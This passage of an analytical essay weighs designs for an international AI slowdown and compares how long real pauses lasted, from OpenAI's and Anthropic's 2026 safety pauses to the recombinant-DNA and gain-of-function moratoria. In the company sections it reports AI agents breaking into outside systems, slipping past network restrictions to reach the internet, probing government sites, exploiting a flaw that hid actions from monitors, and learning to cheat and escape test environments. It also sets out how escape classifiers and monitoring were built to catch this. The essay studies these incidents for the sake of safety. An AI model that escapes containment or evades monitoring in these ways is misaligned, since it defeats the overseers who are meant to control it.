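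During a slowdown, new methods would accumulate along with chips. Regulators would have banned some published techniques as too dangerous, and a country that left the deal could start using all of them at once. More companies and countries would also have enough computing power to start an intelligence explosion, and any government that expected another to start one would be tempted to go first.

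Davidson accepts that the chips built during a slowdown matter little to someone who thinks a race would be 99% likely to cause extinction anyway. They matter much more if, without them, a shortage of computing power would have prevented an intelligence explosion and kept the risk at, say, 10%, because they could then cause the disaster the slowdown was supposed to prevent.

### Would anyone destroy the data centres?

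*AI 2040* describes a deal meant to prevent this by making it self-defeating for either country to break it. The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China can destroy them, and China puts its own in Canada. The chips also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running.

The threat might not work quickly enough. If inspectors took several days to notice a violation, the intelligence explosion could already be over. The cheating country could also copy its AI elsewhere or send troops to defend the site. With three or more leading powers, some would have to rely on a rival to destroy a third country's data centres.

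Forethought's most serious doubt is whether a country would carry out its threat to destroy the other's data centres if the other cheated. In nuclear deterrence, neither side attacks because the other would strike back. The same fear would discourage China from destroying American data centres after the United States cheated, since China would lose its own in return. Each country also keeps its pre-deal computing power in storage, so after mutual destruction China would have about a tenth as much as the United States instead of about half. Both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, or the cheating country could rebuild quickly.

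The signal for retaliation would also be unclear. The critic who objected to the lack of a dispute procedure points out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas the evidence of a dangerous AI project might be the judgement of experts, who often disagree. A government might suspect its rival of using the agreement as a pretext to wreck its economy. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. That would remove human hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy.

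### Limiting chips and improving methods slowly

Davidson would start with the opposite of Plan A. To keep the overhang small, governments would ban new AI chips and chip factories, and let capabilities rise slowly through better methods.

Chipmaking capacity seems hard to replace quickly. A commenter in the AI Futures Project's discussion says China has been trying since about 2019 to build its own version of the most advanced chipmaking machine. The commenter cites a Reuters report that a team completed a prototype in 2025 and that the government wanted working chips from it by 2028. Even if the team meets that target, the effort will have taken nearly a decade, with state backing and former employees of the only company that makes such machines.

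This approach has two main drawbacks. With a fixed supply of computing power, developers may have to use smaller models whose reasoning people can't read, which would make alignment harder. Better methods also leak to hidden projects more easily than chips do. Governments could reduce this by strengthening security, favoring methods that work only at large scale, and designing software to run badly on other people's chips.

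Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but he would begin with his own because it is easier to reverse. If the unreadable models looked dangerous, governments could allow more chips. Under Plan A, they would have to destroy extremely valuable data centres and factories to change course.

The better starting point depends partly on which failure is likely to come first. Lifland sees a more than one-in-three chance that the deal declines within five years, while the AI Futures Project expects a hidden project to need over a decade. If both are right, the overhang is the more urgent danger, and that favours limiting chips. But letting methods improve faster could cut years off the hidden project's timetable, and nobody has estimated how many.

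### What fragility means for the length

It may seem obvious that a fragile deal should be a short one, but that is true only if failure would be worse than ending the slowdown on purpose. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe if people go ahead carefully now, falling at a rate *r* as research continues. Each year there is a chance *h* that the deal fails and a race begins, with a fixed risk *q*. Waiting is worthwhile while *rp* is greater than *h*(*q* − *p*), so people should go ahead when

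*p* = *hq*/(*r* + *h*)

The chance that a deal will fail is a reason to plan a shorter wait only because the race that followed would be more dangerous than going ahead on purpose. If the two were equally risky, people would lose nothing by having tried to wait longer.

The table gives the best length for a slowdown at different yearly chances of failure. For illustration, it assumes that the risk starts at 20% and halves every five years, and it ignores deaths and other disasters during the wait. The 5% column roughly matches the four nuclear agreements, and the 9% column matches Lifland's estimate.

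| Risk in a race after failure | 2% a year | 5% a year | 9% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15 years | 10 years | 7 years |
| 30% | 12 years | 7 years | 4 years |
| 50% | 8 years | 3 years | 6 weeks |

If a deal has a 9% chance of failing each year, a compute overhang that raised the risk in a race from 30% to 50% would cut the best wait from about four years to six weeks. But making a fragile deal stronger lowers the overall risk much more than choosing the best length for it. With a 30% risk in a race, a four-year wait under the same deal lowers the overall risk from 20% to about 17%. If governments could reduce the yearly chance of failure to 2%, the best wait would be 12 years and the overall risk would fall to about 9%.

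The fragility of a deal is also a strong reason to do as much as possible in the early years. At Lifland's rate, the deal has an 82–84% chance of still working after two years, but only 36–42% after ten. Researchers should give priority to work that would still help in a race, such as better AI control, and start at once on the serial theory work that Soares describes.

A simple limit on the computing power used for training might hold better in those years than rules requiring regulators to judge every safety argument, since violations would be clearer. But the limit would have to fall as methods improved. If methods became three times as efficient each year, MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would have to drop to 10<sup>21</sup> in a little over six years. The lower limit would be a tenth of what its draft treaty now lets anyone use without permission.

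## What actual pauses lasted and achieved

No government has tried an agreement like these, but OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their work in 2026 after their models broke into other organisations' systems. Those pauses were for repairs and lasted days or weeks. Two earlier pauses in biology, which allowed time to set rules, lasted seven months and more than three years.

Neither company says it stopped all its work on more capable AI, so capabilities may have kept rising throughout.

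### OpenAI's summer pause

Fortune (2026) reported that the July attack on Hugging Face also reached four other services. In response, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then checked each piece of work before letting it resume.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a slowdown prompted by early evidence that Astra, a model the company was preparing to release, might be able to break into many well-protected systems without human help. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well, on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

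During the pause, OpenAI isolated its research systems better and extended its monitoring. It now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying behaviour, and expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, and this extra computing continues after the pause.

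OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after meeting its new safety and security requirements, but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. It doesn't say when the hold on the large run began. If the hold began on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, it lasted about five and a half weeks.

OpenAI both set the requirements and decided that it had met them. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) offers some evidence that the work helped. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, an older model without its usual safeguards tried to reach forbidden targets 56% of the time, while Astra never did. This result is encouraging for one known fault but provides little evidence about faults nobody had thought to test.

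### The September pause

OpenAI had a different failure on 20 September, 23 days after restarting the large run. An agent in training got past the network restrictions meant to keep it off the live internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring caught this, but the run didn't stop automatically. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

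OpenAI called the incident much less severe than some earlier ones, but still paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system for other weaknesses. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026) instead links the pause to incidents on government websites, which OpenAI had disclosed a few hours earlier, on 25 September. Both may have contributed to the pause.

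OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, so the company seems to be counting from the day it stopped the affected run. If the wider pause began on 25 September, it lasted about six days. OpenAI mentions reinforcement learning and internal use in describing the restart, so customers probably kept access to released models.

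Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still had some connection to the internet. OpenAI fixed these, tightened its network restrictions, and decided to train its most capable models with no internet access at all. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as citing "the current state of alignment research" among its reasons. The pause therefore ended because OpenAI had contained its models better, rather than learned to trust them. OpenAI also abandoned the model that had got past the restrictions.

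Outsiders had little chance to judge the restart, because OpenAI did not announce it until three weeks later, on 23 October. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had reported several vulnerabilities found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards. The two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

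### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during testing. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident on 4 August. Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests. For several weeks it also stopped using its higher-risk training environments, the sets of tasks on which models practise and earn rewards.

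During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. For training, it used a modified version intended to avoid rewarding models for evading the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August. The remaining environments had to wait for human review or a better classifier. This seems a sensible way to restart, since low-risk work doesn't have to wait until the hardest problems are fixed.

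Anthropic had already frozen all changes to its training environments for about a month in April because it was creating environments faster than it could check them. It had also discovered that some runs were accidentally training models on their own written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. During the freeze, the company rebuilt the system and found problems in more than 10% of the environments.

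An experiment suggests this was worth the time. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, while Anthropic's public models did nothing as bad. But a month of repairs did not remove every faulty environment, partly because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

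Anthropic delayed its next model because it wanted a higher standard of alignment and better protection against theft of the model, according to Amodei's essay, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). The delay did not follow an incident. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic moved technical staff to this work and also paused the general release of new advanced models. The company says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, and it would extend the delay if the work was not going well enough by January, according to UNN.

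Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He announced it 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when investors had an obvious interest in faster releases. The delay is a small example of Greenblatt's Plan C, which allows two to nine months.

### The recombinant-DNA moratorium

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria. The group wanted to wait until researchers understood the hazards better or could stop the new organisms from spreading. It proposed an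 international meeting for early 1975.

The meeting took place on schedule that February at Asilomar in California, about seven months after the letter. Researchers had widely respected the moratorium. Nobody yet knew how dangerous the experiments were, but the participants agreed that most could go ahead with precautions that matched the suspected risk. They kept the most dangerous ones off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal guidelines 16 months later.

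Much of the evidence about the danger came after research resumed. In 1979, for example, researchers working under strict containment reported that DNA from a mouse virus was far less infectious inside bacteria than the virus itself. NIH relaxed its rules as such results came in. The moratorium gave scientists time to agree on precautions, which then let them study the danger. The Asilomar organisers had left biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda, and the conference did not resolve either issue.

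### The gain-of-function funding pause

In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS, meaning experiments that might make these viruses more harmful or easier to spread. Officials expected to need about a year to review the risks and write a policy, but the pause lasted three years and two months.

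Half of the pause came after the government's advisory board delivered its recommendations in May 2016. NIH lifted the pause only in December 2017, once the health department had adopted a procedure for reviewing proposals.

An earlier voluntary pause also overran. In January 2012, influenza researchers agreed to a 60-day pause in work on making bird flu more transmissible, but they did not resume until a year later.

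The funding pause initially affected about 20 projects, and NIH later allowed roughly half of them to continue. The pause did not bind privately funded laboratories or other countries. The new procedure set out how officials should review experiments, but scientists still disagreed about which were worth the risk. In May 2025 the White House ordered another halt to funding for dangerous gain-of-function research while officials wrote a stricter policy.

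### Repairs, rules and alignment

| Pause | What it waited for | Expected length | Actual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Better isolation and monitoring | Not announced beforehand | 2 weeks, or about 5.5 for the largest run |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | A way to block escapes | Not announced beforehand | Several weeks, longer for some environments |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | A closed gap and more security tests | No date set | 6 to 11 days |
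| Anthropic, from November 2026 | Better security and alignment | At least 6 weeks | Not over by the end of November |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A meeting to agree on precautions | Until early 1975 | 7 months |
| Bird flu, 2012–13 | Public discussion and new safeguards | 60 days | 1 year |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | A government policy | About 1 year | 3 years 2 months |

The companies could finish quickly because they mostly knew what had gone wrong and could test whether their fixes worked, while governments and scientists needed longer because they had to agree on rules. The timetable for a slowdown that depends on new laws or a treaty should therefore be based on the biology cases. The opening pause in *AI 2040* lasts about six months, close to the seven months before Asilomar. If American and Chinese officials took as long as American officials alone took over gain-of-function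 research, the pause would last more than three years.

Repair times can also mislead if a new fault appears soon after each restart, and OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again. Suppose a company had an incident every two months, roughly the gap between OpenAI's July disclosure and its September incident, and stopped all progress for 11 days each time. It would lose about 66 days a year, so it would need about five and a half years to gain one extra year for safety work, the lower end of what Amodei has asked for. The real delay to progress would probably be smaller, since these pauses stopped only some of the work.

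None of these cases measures how long it would take to align AI that exceeds human ability. The companies were dealing with models that people could still monitor, contain and shut down, and they restarted when they thought they could again keep the models under control. They did not wait for evidence that a more capable successor would be trustworthy when people could no longer check it. Anthropic says that monitoring models and preventing them from cheating in training become harder as the models advance, so even repairs like these may take longer for later systems.

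Seven pauses are also too few to give a typical length, and the result depends heavily on which cases are included. The table leaves out bans that have not ended, such as those on human reproductive cloning, which many countries adopted after the birth of Dolly the sheep became public in 1997. It also leaves out calls for a pause that no leading developer followed, such as the 2023 letter. Companies may have paused at other times without disclosing it.

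Each pause in the table also covered only part of its field. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work while their competitors continued. The recombinant-DNA moratorium came closest to covering everyone who could do the banned experiments, but few laboratories could do them in 1974. Hardly any industry existed to object, since Genentech, the first major company to use the technology, was founded in 1976.

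Asilomar let research restart under containment and learn from the results, an approach that resembles the early years of Plan A. It suited bacteria because they don't look for weaknesses in a laboratory's precautions, whereas OpenAI's agents found weaknesses in almost every connected service they tested.
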